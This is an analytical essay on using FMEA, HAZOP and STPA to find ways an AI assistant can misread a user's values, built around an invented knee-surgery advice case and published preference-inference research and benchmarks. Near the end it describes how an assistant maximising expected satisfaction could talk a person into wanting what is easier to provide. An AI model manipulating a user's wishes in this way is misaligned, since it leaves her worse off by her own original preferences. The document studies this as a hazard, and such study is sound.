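# Using hazard analysis to list the ways an AI assistant can misread a user's values

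## AI assistants, inferred preferences and three methods of hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is the practice of working out, before a system goes into use, how it could do harm. Engineers developed its main methods for weapons, chemical plants and aircraft, where the harm was usually an explosion or a crash. An AI assistant can run exactly as designed and still give bad advice, because the advice is based on a wrong inference about what the user wants. Analysts can apply the older methods to that fault too, though hardly anyone has published such an analysis.

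A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks options for a person, who may accept, change or reject them. Hospitals have long used one kind, clinical decision support, which *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes as a set of tools that help clinicians with diagnosis and treatment, such as automatic alerts, guidelines and ready-made sets of orders for a given condition. An alert about two drugs that interact badly is right or wrong whatever the patient prefers, but the quality of advice to have an operation depends partly on what the patient hopes to get from it and what she would hate to give up.

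People state few of these preferences. Wilson, George and O'Sullivan (2015), in *Computation and Complexity of Preference Inference Based on Hierarchical Models*, observe that users have limited patience for being questioned, which leaves a system with a very incomplete picture of them. An assistant that asked about every daily activity before offering any help would probably lose most of its users. So the assistant uses preference inference, which means working out what a person wants from words, choices and other signals instead of a full statement. The result is a user model, the system's current estimate of what the person wants, knows and needs.

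Wilson and colleagues give preference inference a strict logical form. The system starts with a set of candidate accounts of the user's preferences and throws out those that conflict with what the user has said. It then infers a preference only if every remaining candidate agrees on it. This sounds safe, but a great deal depends on which candidates the designer admitted at the start. In a small case from their paper, three options carry costs on three criteria, and lower is better:

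| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the user reports that she prefers A to B. If the designer assumes that people rank criteria strictly, one after another, then criterion 1 must come first for her, since it is the only one on which A does better than B. The system therefore infers that she also prefers A to C. But a user who gives criteria 1 and 3 equal weight and adds them up gets a total of 1 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. She still prefers A to B, but she is indifferent between A and C. The inferred preference for A over C comes from the designer's assumption and is not supported by what the user said.

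A user's behaviour is no more reliable a guide to their preferences than what they say. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), a study of software that picks content for people, discusses work on how users' consumption may not reflect their preferences. It also treats recommendations as shifting preferences over time, so the system partly measures its own effects.

Current language models miss unstated needs at a measurable rate. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, deducts marks when an output meets the explicit request but misses an implicit need. Over 77 tasks, frontier models lost 16.5 such marks per 100 scored components, and cheaper models lost 22.3. An AI judge sorted the deductions into types, so the split between types is approximate. Producing files on request is also quite different from advising on a personal decision. I would not apply these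 rates to medical advice, but they give little reason to think the problem has gone away.

When two people talk, they notice many such errors quickly. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites research in which speakers stopped to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes, and other research in which people did this less often when they knew they were addressing an artificial agent. If users are slow to correct an assistant, there is more reason to think through its likely errors beforehand.

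### Loss, hazard, cause and control

Safety engineers give four ordinary words fairly exact meanings. The definitions here follow Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook on the newest of the three methods.

A loss is an outcome that someone with a stake in the system wants to avoid. Leveson and Thomas count death and injury as losses, along with damage to reputation, leaks of sensitive information and dissatisfied customers. By this definition, a patient suffers a loss when she ends up with a treatment she would not have chosen if the advice had reflected what she cares about.

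A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. Leveson and Thomas define it a little more strictly, requiring some worst-case environment in which the state will lead to a loss. In their example, a chemical plant's release of toxic material is a hazard even if the wind carries the material away from the town and nobody is hurt. They separate hazards from losses because designers can influence the release but not the wind. Similarly, an assistant's designers have some control over the user model on which its advice is based, but much less over whether a tired person follows that advice without questioning it.

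Causes are whatever brings the system into the hazardous state. Leveson and Thomas warn beginners against listing "brake failure" or "operator is distracted" as hazards, because these are causes, and an analyst who names a component too early tends to overlook other ways the system can reach the same state.

A control is anything that keeps the system out of a hazardous state or limits the loss once it is there. Leveson and Thomas use the word broadly, to include interlocks, backup parts and maintenance procedures as well as regulation, insurance and the courts. In an advice system, asking the user a question before showing the recommendation would be a control, and so would requiring a clinician to review any advice to operate.

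### Three methods

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the oldest of the three. IEEE's reference entry *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* traces it to the US military in the 1940s and to a first formal document, MIL-P-1629, in 1949. NASA wrote its own version for the Apollo programme, *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966), to find the hardware items that contributed most to unreliability and to danger for the crew. However, *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) notes that sources disagree about both the year and the inventor, and that some credit Ford with creating the method in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were using it before then. The analyst takes each component or process step in turn and asks how it could fail to do its job and what would follow. Each failure mode gets a row in a table, with ratings for severity, likelihood and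 the chance of catching the failure in time. Many teams multiply these ratings into a single risk priority number.

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) dates it to the 1970s, while *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) dates it to the 1960s. The international standard is IEC 61882. A team from several disciplines takes an attribute of the process, such as temperature or flow, and asks what would happen if it deviated from what the designers intended. The team uses guide words such as NO, MORE and REVERSE to think of possible deviations. The output is again a table, which lists each deviation with its possible causes, consequences, safeguards and actions to take. The method is based on the theory that risk comes from deviations from design or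 operating intentions, as *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) states. The team therefore needs to know the intention first. A chemical plant has drawings that show it, but an inferred preference has to be compared with what the person really wants, which no such document records.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a much newer method. Leveson and Thomas developed it from an accident model called STAMP, which treats safety as a problem of control more than of broken parts. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. The software registered the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The legs behaved as expected and the software followed its requirements, which did not mention the false signals. Analysts using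 STPA therefore draw the system as a control loop to find which actions, taken or omitted in which circumstances, would put it in a hazardous state, and why a controller might act that way. They produce linked lists of losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and the scenarios that explain those actions, and each entry traces back to a loss that stakeholders named at the start. Leveson and Thomas intend the method for any loss that stakeholders find unacceptable, including losses of privacy and performance, which makes it more natural to apply to misread wishes.

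### A running example: the knee assistant

In this invented case, an AI assistant helps a woman with knee osteoarthritis choose between total knee replacement surgery, injections and an exercise programme. She wants less pain. She refused surgery two years ago, and her record does not include the reason. She kneels to pray, but she has not told the assistant because it never asked and it did not occur to her that software recommending treatments would need to know. The assistant works in six steps.

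| Step | What the assistant does | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect signals | Gathers what she types and what her health record contains | A message asking for less pain; a two-year-old refusal of surgery |
| 2. Infer preferences | Turns the signals into wants and gives each a weight | Pain relief matters most; she dislikes surgery |
| 3. Fill gaps | Supplies a typical patient's value where it has no signal | Kneeling matters little |
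| 4. Rank options | Scores the three treatments against the user model | Exercise leads if the old refusal weighs heavily, surgery if it does not |
| 5. Present one | Shows the top option with a short reason | She sees one recommendation |
| 6. Update on the reply | Revises the user model from her answer | "Maybe later" has to count as something |

The third step has some basis in evidence. In the interview study *What recovery domains are important following a total knee replacement?*, most participants felt that kneeling was not important to them. Some had already stopped kneeling because of their arthritis, and some had never tried it after the operation because they believed they were not supposed to. An assistant that assumed the typical answer would be right about most of these people but wrong about the woman in the example.

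Whether the error matters depends on how surgery affects patients' ability to kneel. Nadeem, Mundi and Chaudhry (2021), in *Surgery-related predictors of kneeling ability following total knee arthroplasty*, reviewed 36 studies with 12,626 patients. They found that 36.8% of patients could kneel after at least one year of follow-up and 47.6% after at least three years. In one study they cite, 94% of patients expected before surgery that they would be able to kneel a year after it. They also note that kneeling matters to patients for religious, cultural and work reasons.

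These figures are quite uncertain. The individual studies that Nadeem and colleagues cite range from 12% to 90%, and what patients report about their own kneeling can differ from what they can do by up to 32%. Teaching may help. In *Factors preventing kneeling in a group of pre-educated patients*, 57 of 82 patients could kneel at 12 months, which is well above the pooled rate, but those numbers include no comparison group, so the teaching may not be the reason. A pad may help too. In *Pressure dispersion pad use allows patients to kneel comfortably*, Watamori, Hino and colleagues found that even patients who could not otherwise kneel after the operation could do so on a pad that spread the pressure. Kneeling may still be possible after a knee replacement, but it is in serious doubt, and a person who prays on her knees would want to know that before she decides whether to have the operation.

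Surgery may still be the right choice for her. Arthritis itself stops some people from kneeling, and she might accept the risk to relieve her pain, or learn to use a pad. Her refusal two years ago doesn't settle much either, since it could reflect a lasting fear of operations or just a bad month. The hazard is that the assistant recommends from a user model that leaves out something she cares about. One possible loss is that she has the operation and can no longer pray as she used to. Another is that she goes on living with pain that surgery would have relieved, because the assistant read too much into her earlier refusal. The cause of the first loss might lie in step 3, and that of the second in step 2.

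### How much has anyone published?

Eight searches, seven on the preprint server arXiv and one on the open web, found no published study that applies FMEA, HAZOP or STPA to preference inference. A search this small can miss studies, and it would not find a company's unpublished analysis. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long report on roughly similar systems, said that FMEA and STPA could in principle help with the risks of AI, but that it was unclear whether anyone had used them in practice. Applications to AI have appeared since, but in several different ways they do not extend to the user's wishes.

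The closest example is a calendar agent that resolves clashes in a user's diary and emails the other people involved. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to this agent. The analysis begins by listing what each stakeholder values and turning each value into a loss. Users value privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. Other attendees value timely notice, so a late update is also a loss. In the paper's example, the agent moves a work meeting to make room for a clinic appointment and reveals the nature of the appointment to colleagues. The method starts from values, as an analysis of the knee assistant needs to. But the analysts supply those values at the design stage, and the paper does not examine how an agent might wrongly infer what a particular user wants.

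Thomas and colleagues come close to covering misread values in their STPA of clinical decision support at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Their losses include a decline in the patient's quality of life, which could cover a treatment that leaves a patient unable to pray. Their hazards include a system that does not accurately reflect the patient's condition, but not one that fails to reflect the patient's wishes.

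Studies of assistive robots focus on people but examine faults other than misread preferences. Guiochet applied HAZOP to a robotic walker that helps frail patients stand up, where the danger is a fall. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) used STPA to analyse user errors with a robot that hands over medicine. The mammography study is more relevant because it allows the analyst to model what a human operator knows and intends, but the model contains the analyst's assumptions about the operator, not the machine's inferences.

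Researchers who have adapted these methods to machine learning in general have mostly examined the system's internals and the organisation around it. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) applies guide words to data and models. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) sets out an FMEA for AI that covers failures originating in data, models, tools, human and organisational processes, adversaries and governance. A misread preference could fall under several of these categories but has no category of its own. Researchers have also studied how recommender systems mistake and alter what people want, but without using hazard analysis. Abbaschian's catalogue of eleven ways in which misunderstanding arises, spreads or goes unnoticed does cover AI agents, but it comes from a synthesis of nine research fields rather than from a hazard analysis.

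The evidence for using these methods on inferred preferences is therefore indirect. Worked tables for the knee assistant illustrate the kind of entry each method produces, but they do not show how often real assistants make the error in a given row, or whether filling in such a table would help a team build a better product.

The transfer may also be harder than the robot studies suggest. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI systems in general, notes that engineers have traditionally applied the method where people agree on what is unsafe. Everyone agrees that an aircraft should not crash, but whether the knee assistant erred in recommending surgery depends on what the woman wants, which she may not have decided herself.

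## What counts as misreading a person's values

No document records what the woman wants, so a team studying the knee assistant needs something else to check the user model against. This reference standard is the account of a person's preferences that an analyst uses to judge whether an inference is right or wrong. EHAZOP, a variant of HAZOP, uses the user's own expectations. Several other standards are possible, and they can conflict even when applied to the same woman on the same day.

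In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things that an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Revealed preferences are those an observer infers from a person's choices. Instructions are the easiest to observe, but Gabriel warns against following them too literally, citing King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish. He also asks what a system should do when the user lacks important information about her own situation. A patient who does not know how many people can kneel after a knee replacement is in that position.

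### Four standards for one patient

An analyst could use the woman's past choices as the standard. Her record shows that she refused surgery two years ago, so by this standard the assistant should give the refusal a lot of weight and rank exercise first. She also chooses to kneel every day, but that isn't in her record, so an analyst who used only recorded choices would find nothing wrong with the assistant's assumption that kneeling matters little.

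Judging by her stated wishes gives the opposite result. She typed that she wants less pain, and an assistant that takes this at face value will put surgery first. On this standard, the error would be to let a two-year-old refusal outweigh her current request. The standard is attractive because it treats her as the authority on her own wants, but it covers only what she thought to mention.

A third standard is what she would want if she were informed. She would know how doubtful kneeling is after the operation, and that a pad can help. Suppose that, knowing this, she would try injections first and keep the operation in reserve. The assistant's error is then its assumption about kneeling, which neither of the other standards revealed.

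The last candidate is what she endorses later. Suppose she has the operation, finds that she can't kneel, gets used to praying on a chair, and says a year later that she would choose surgery again. By that standard surgery was right, and an assistant that gave kneeling great weight would have misread her. But she might have been equally content after a year of exercise. If so, she would have endorsed whichever option the assistant recommended. Her endorsement also comes too late for an analyst who wants to find hazards before anyone uses the system.

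| Standard | Treatment it favours in this case | What it counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Past choices on record | Exercise | Giving the old refusal little weight |
| Stated wishes | Surgery | Letting the old refusal outweigh her request |
| Informed wishes | Injections first | Assuming that kneeling matters little |
| Later endorsement | Surgery, if she had it and is content | Giving kneeling more weight than she later gives it |

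An assistant that recommends surgery is right by two of these standards and wrong by the other two, so a count of its misreadings would mean very little unless the analyst said which standard they had applied.

Some critics would reject the whole table, because every row assumes that a ranking of outcomes can capture what the woman cares about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences leave out much of what people's values mean, and that some values may have no common scale. She may see prayer as a duty that she would not give up for any amount of pain relief. If so, the assistant misreads her when it weighs kneeling against pain, however much weight it gives to kneeling. The paper proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, negotiated and agreed on by the people affected. Such a standard might require the knee assistant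 to ask every patient about kneeling and religious practice before it recommends an operation.

An analyst could check from a transcript whether the assistant asked the right questions, without knowing the patient's wishes. But the assistant can ask them all and draw the wrong conclusion from the answers, so the analyst still needs an account of the patient's preferences.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current methods of training language models on human preferences for treating those preferences as homogeneous and static. The knee assistant does both when it assumes she has the typical patient's values in step 3 and that a refusal from two years ago still holds in step 2.

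### Why behaviour alone does not settle it

More observation resolves some ambiguities about a user's values, as an example with three options from Wilson and colleagues shows. Suppose the user says only that A is at least as good as B. A user who considers only criterion 1 would choose C over B, because C scores 1 and B scores 2, and lower scores are better. A user who adds up criteria 1 and 2 would choose B over C, because B totals 2 and C totals 3. Both ways of choosing fit what she said, and asking her to compare B and C would show which one she uses.

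The problem gets much worse when people act against their own preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this worry is justified. It describes a person by two hidden parts. The reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and must infer a pair that would produce it, so that p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the observer already knows what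 the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add no information.

Even then, they show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed behaviour.

The woman's refusal makes a small worked case. There is one situation, in which a surgeon offers the operation, and there are two actions.

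| What she wants | Reward for accepting | Reward for refusing | How she decides | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid surgery | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the higher reward | Refuses |
| To have surgery | 0 | −1 | Takes the action with the lower reward | Refuses |
| Neither in particular | 0 | 0 | Refuses whatever the rewards are | Refuses |

If the surgeon asked again a year later and she refused again, all three accounts would still fit. The second looks absurd as written, since nobody systematically picks what they want least, but a milder version in which she wants the operation and says no out of fear is easy to believe. An assistant will steer her away from surgery if it adopts the first account and towards it if it adopts the second.

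The possible damage is large. In this literature, regret is the value a person loses because a system did not act in the best way for her. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever a system does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. If a person's behaviour rules out no reward function, the system cannot exclude this one as hers.

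The paper's main result is that choosing the simplest account, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data, does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. By this measure, contrived accounts like the three in the table are among the simplest, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account of a person needs a longer program, since it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Reversing both halves of an account, so that the person wants the opposite and pursues it backwards, adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity cannot separate a wish for surgery from a wish to avoid it.

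The last step is weaker than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it informally and label it a conjecture, partly because nobody has formally defined a realistic account. Their results on simplicity also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, and what counts as reasonable is an open question.

People infer each other's wants all the time and often agree about them, which may seem to contradict the proof. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people do this. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that people do not get these from observation alone. The proof therefore doesn't rule out preference inference, but it does show that a designer has to give the system such assumptions as well as data.

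Whoever built the knee assistant assumed, perhaps without noticing, that a patient who refuses surgery does not want it. This is a normative assumption, and an analyst can write it down and ask what would happen to the advice if it were false. I think this is the most useful part of the argument for hazard analysis.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, compares the situation to two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data can distinguish them, and a scientist can use either one for prediction. An adviser is worse off, because two accounts of the woman that predict the same refusal can lead to opposite advice.

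Asking her doesn't strictly get around the proof, since her answer is one more piece of behaviour that could be explained away by assuming a sufficiently strange planner. In practice it helps a great deal, because assuming that a woman means it when she says prayer matters to her is far safer than assuming that an old refusal had a particular reason.

Knowing how someone reached a decision also helps identify what they value. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confident play that he will. The two motives are opposites in this hand but lead to the same call. An observer who could see whether she was studying the cards or Bob's behaviour would have a much better idea of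 her motive.

Informed wishes seem to me the best of the four standards for the knee assistant, provided the analyst fixes them before the assistant gives any advice. None of the other three exposes the kneeling error. An analyst can approximate informed wishes, though only roughly, by telling a patient the main facts and then asking what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which even the order of the questions changed how people judged their own values, and other research in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Two careful analysts could therefore question the same patient and arrive at somewhat different standards.

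### Inferring a preference against the evidence of choices

Evans and colleagues built one normative assumption into a model and compared its conclusions with people's. Their study is about ten years old and very simple by current standards, but it shows clearly how such an assumption affects a model's conclusions.

The assumption is that people discount the future hyperbolically. In the simplest version, a reward that is d days away counts for its value divided by 1 + d. Then $100 today counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow as 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days counts as about 3.2 and $110 in 31 days as about 3.4, so the same person plans to wait for the $110. When day 30 arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

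A simulated person walks across a small map to a place to eat. One type of person prefers the vegetarian cafe and sets off towards it, but passes a donut shop on the way and gives in to temptation. Another has the same preferences but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route around the shop.

Fifty subjects saw three such walks. Two ended at the donut shop, and one took the longer route to the cafe. Although the person had chosen donuts more often, 54% of the subjects inferred that the person preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues' model gave that preference a probability of 0.59. A model without the assumption about temptation inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the walk to the cafe only as noise.

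The match between the two numbers is less impressive than it looks, because the 54% is a share of people and the 0.59 is one model's degree of confidence, so there is no particular reason for them to be equal. The sample was also small. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 points either way, but if each subject gave a single answer, 27 people out of 50 would normally give a margin of about 14. The experiment is decent evidence that many people don't simply assume that the most frequent choice is the preferred one, but poor evidence that most people infer the cafe.

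The study also cannot show that the 54% who did so were right, because the diner was a figure on a map and had no preferences to check. Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their reference standard and said that finding alternatives was a priority for later work. Their model applies its own standard, defining a preference as what the person values before any discounting. An analyst who inferred preferences from past choices would count the 54% as mistaken.

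### Four kinds of error in a phone assistant

In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) get around the missing standard by inventing a user called Jordan Avery. The benchmark, from Ohio State University and Apple, runs on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps full of Jordan's data. An AI agent receives a log of 3,051 things Jordan has done and then carries out tasks on the phone. It can also question a second AI model that plays Jordan and answers only what the agent asks.

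Each of the 130 tasks leaves something out. If Jordan asks for a table at "my usual restaurant", the assistant can find the restaurant in the log but has to ask how many people are coming. The designers labelled every missing detail as either inferable from the log or available only by asking, and 58.5% of the tasks have at least one detail that requires asking. The reference standard is a hidden profile and a list of intended answers. Where the log gave weak or mixed evidence of a preference, human reviewers edited the data until the preference was clear. This makes the scoring clean, but an analyst of the knee assistant would have to interpret the kind of weak or mixed evidence that the reviewers removed.

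The test covered seven current models. They completed between 77.5% and 91.6% of the required operations, but got everything right for Jordan in only 26.2% to 47.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 did best on both measures. The models rarely asked questions, and even Opus 5 obtained less than half of the details that only Jordan could supply.

Ning and colleagues then reviewed every failed task of two models by hand, 79 from Claude Sonnet 5 and 96 from Qwen3.8-27B. They sorted the errors into four types by whether the log contained the answer and whether the agent had noticed there was anything to decide. In the table, the examples for the two kinds of inference change the knee case slightly, so that the woman has typed that her knee hurts most when she gets down to pray.

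| Error | What happens | Example from the benchmark | Example from the knee assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference | The evidence is there, and the agent considers it but draws the wrong conclusion | Starts recording a run as the "usual morning workout", though Jordan has recently switched to cycling | Infers that she would be glad to stop kneeling |
| Missed inference | The evidence is there, but the agent never considers the question | Books a restaurant without the bar seating Jordan usually picks there | Records the pain and ignores the mention of prayer |
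| Silent default | Only the user knows, and the agent lets a preset value stand without considering it | Books a trip on the dates the app had already filled in | Leaves "kneeling matters little" in place |
| Silent guess | Only the user knows, and the agent notices the gap but fills it without asking | Books a car that is one seat too small for Jordan and some friends | Notices that the old refusal has no reason attached and settles on fear |

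At least one of the four errors occurred in 89% of Sonnet 5's failures (about 70 of 79 tasks) and 84% of Qwen's (about 81 of 96). The mix of error types was similar in the two models, which Ning and colleagues suggest comes from optimising agents to finish tasks on their own. They found that in its written reasoning, Qwen often considered whether to ask, then guessed.

The remedy depends on the type of error. When Ning and colleagues gave Qwen the 50 most relevant events from the log instead of none, its score on inferable details rose from 35% to 63%, but its score on the details only Jordan knew barely changed. It also asked fewer questions, and the share of those details it obtained by asking fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. A longer health record might help the knee assistant interpret the old refusal. It would not show that the woman prays on her knees unless somebody had written that down,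 and it might make the assistant less likely to ask.

Ning and colleagues also had the agents look for gaps and ask about them before starting a task. Sonnet 5 then obtained 85.0% of the details that only Jordan could supply, up from 25.7%, and its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. But the share of its requests that were necessary fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. A real patient, unlike the simulated Jordan, can get tired of questions.

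The benchmark's error frequencies should not be generalized to other settings. The reviewers chose Jordan's intended answers to differ from the apps' preset values wherever they could, so a default that an agent accepts without thinking is usually wrong in the benchmark. The knee assistant's default about kneeling is right for most patients, so the error is rarer and harder to notice. Silent defaults and silent guesses can also look identical from outside. If the assistant ends up with "kneeling matters little", an analyst needs some record of its reasoning to know whether it ever treated the question as open.

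### Correct readings, bad advice and changed wishes

A misreading is a difference between the assistant's user model and the person's preferences that could change the advice. To check whether a misreading mattered, an analyst can replace the assistant's user model with a correct one, rerun the remaining steps, and see whether the advice changes. An assistant can also understand a person well and still serve her badly, in which case the cause lies outside the user model. About one failure in nine for Sonnet 5, and one in six for Qwen, contained none of the four errors.

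Suppose the assistant has correctly inferred that kneeling is very important to the woman. But it mistakes the share of patients who expected to kneel after surgery for the share who could, so it recommends the operation. Asking her more about her wishes would not help, because the assistant's user model is already right and the error is in its medical facts.

Misreadings can also lead to good advice by luck. An assistant might assume that kneeling doesn't matter to the woman, but also give the old refusal too much weight and so recommend exercise. She carries on praying as before and has no complaint, so anyone who looked only at outcomes would find nothing wrong. But if the designers later corrected the weight on the refusal, the assistant would start recommending surgery to people like her. The assumption about kneeling therefore belongs on the list of hazards even while another error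 hides it.

An assistant can also end up with an accurate user model by changing the person. Suppose it tells the woman every week that most patients don't miss kneeling, and after two months she agrees. Its user model, which was wrong at the start, now matches her. An analyst who compares the model with her current wishes, or waits for her later endorsement, will find no misreading. The analyst can find the fault only by comparing the model with what she wanted before the advice began. A recommender system that learns from choices it has influenced creates the same difficulty.

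Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. They say that a system overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves her original wants badly. They also show why a system might do this without being designed to manipulate. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an assistant that leaves a person's wishes alone will satisfy them to a degree of 0.60. If it instead talks her into wanting something very easy to provide, the result will be worth 0.56 by her original wishes and 1 by the new ones. If the assistant gives even a 10% probability to the new wishes being her real ones, the expected value of changing her wishes is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.604. That is slightly more than 0.60, so an assistant that maximises expected satisfaction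 will change her wishes, even though this leaves her worse off by her original ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann's own analysis reveals two weaknesses in the definition. First, an analyst applying it has to know what the person originally wanted. This can't be inferred from her behaviour, because everything she does after the change is consistent with her rationally pursuing new wishes. Second, the definition has no neutral baseline, so a system that merely fails to make a person more rational also counts as overriding her.

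Many changes of mind are not faults. If the assistant tells the woman about kneeling pads and she becomes more willing to have the operation, it has done its job. An analyst can distinguish such cases from the weekly persuasion by recording her wishes before the assistant gives any advice, then treating each later change as an event with its own cause. The information about the pads was something she could check and use. The weekly message repeated the same claim about other patients without mentioning that they may never have needed to kneel.

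## Failure mode and effects analysis: errors at each step of the inference

An analyst who has chosen a reference standard, here the woman's informed wishes, still has to find where the knee assistant could depart from it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team writes down what each step should achieve and how it could fail, traces the causes and effects of each failure, scores the failures, and decides which to act on first.

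*Usability Challenges of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) within the V-Model* (Perreault, Gallegos and colleagues, 2024) describes a worksheet that separates failure modes from their causes, which people easily confuse. The failure mode is what the step does wrong, and the cause is why. In the paper's example, a circuit board should send a signal that triggers some monitoring software. The failure mode is the missing signal, and the cause might be a damaged component on the board. The worksheet has two columns for effects. The local effect is that the monitoring doesn't start, and the final effect is that the user gets no warning of an error.

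Step 3 of the knee assistant supplies a value for anything the patient has not mentioned. It fails when it gives kneeling a low value for a woman who prays on her knees. The cause is that the designers copied the typical patient's value and wrote no question about kneeling into step 1. The local effect is a false entry in the user model. The final effect is that she may agree to an operation without learning that it could stop her from praying on her knees.

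### A worksheet for the knee assistant

Going through all six steps in this way might give eight rows.

| Row | Step | Failure mode | Likely cause | Final effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect signals | Takes in the old refusal without its reason | The health record has no field for reasons | The advice rests on a guess about why she refused |
| 2 | Infer preferences | Takes the old refusal as lasting | The designers assumed that a refusal shows a settled wish | She lives with pain that surgery would have relieved |
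| 3 | Infer preferences | Weights pain relief too heavily | Pain is the only thing she typed about | She gets a more drastic treatment than she would choose |
| 4 | Fill gaps | Never considers kneeling | Most patients say that it is unimportant to them | She has surgery and may be unable to pray as before |
| 5 | Rank options | Trades prayer against pain relief | The scoring formula adds up weighted wants | Enough pain relief outweighs something she would not give up |
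| 6 | Present one | Shows one option when two are nearly tied | The screen has room for one | She never hears that injections came close |
| 7 | Update on the reply | Counts "maybe later" as a no | The designers allowed only yes and no | Surgery drops out of later advice |
| 8 | Update on the reply | Counts her acceptance as proof that the user model is right | The assistant gets no other feedback | Earlier errors become harder to correct |

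The failure in row 1 also contributes to the one in row 2, because an assistant that knew why she refused would have less need to guess whether her reason still applied. Recording reasons in step 1 would therefore address much of both problems.

A full worksheet also has a column for existing controls, which would be nearly empty for this assistant. A surgeon will talk to the woman before any operation and might ask about kneeling, which gives at least one chance to catch an error in favour of surgery. Nobody reviews a recommendation to exercise, so an error against surgery may go unchecked.

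Language models can now help teams draw up the list. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* reports that they proposed 79 failure modes that earlier analyses of an automated radiotherapy planning tool had not identified. Three of these scored above the threshold for high risk.

### Scoring and acting on the rows

To decide which rows to deal with first, teams traditionally give each one three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the final effect would be if the failure happened. Occurrence is how likely the failure is. Detection is how hard the failure would be to catch in time to prevent the final effect, so a 10 means that the team has almost no chance of catching it. The risk priority number, or RPN, is the product of the three:

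RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The risk priority number runs from 1 to 1,000, with higher numbers meaning higher priority. The detection scale is easy to get backwards. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes it as running from least to most likely to be detected. A team that followed this literally would give higher priority to the failures it could most easily catch.

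Here are invented scores for three rows of the worksheet.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old refusal taken as lasting (row 2) | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 |
| Kneeling never considered (row 4) | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Pain relief weighted too heavily (row 3) | 5 | 7 | 6 | 210 |

The kneeling error has the highest severity because the woman can't reverse a knee replacement if she regrets it. If the assistant wrongly steers her away from surgery, she may have years of avoidable pain, but she can still have the operation later. Giving too much weight to pain relief is less severe, since she does want less pain. It is also the most common of the three errors, because people who ask an assistant about a knee mostly write about what hurts.

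Only 14 points separate the first row from the last. Suppose a second analyst points out that the assistant will probably give the old refusal as its reason for recommending exercise, so the woman can say that she has changed her mind. The team lowers that row's detection score from 8 to 7. Its RPN falls to 7 × 4 × 7 = 196, and the row moves from first place to last.

Even if each score is off by at most one point, a modest disagreement, the RPN could be anywhere from 126 to 360 for the refusal row, 112 to 360 for the kneeling row, and 120 to 336 for the pain row. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the team has little reason to rank the three rows in any particular order.

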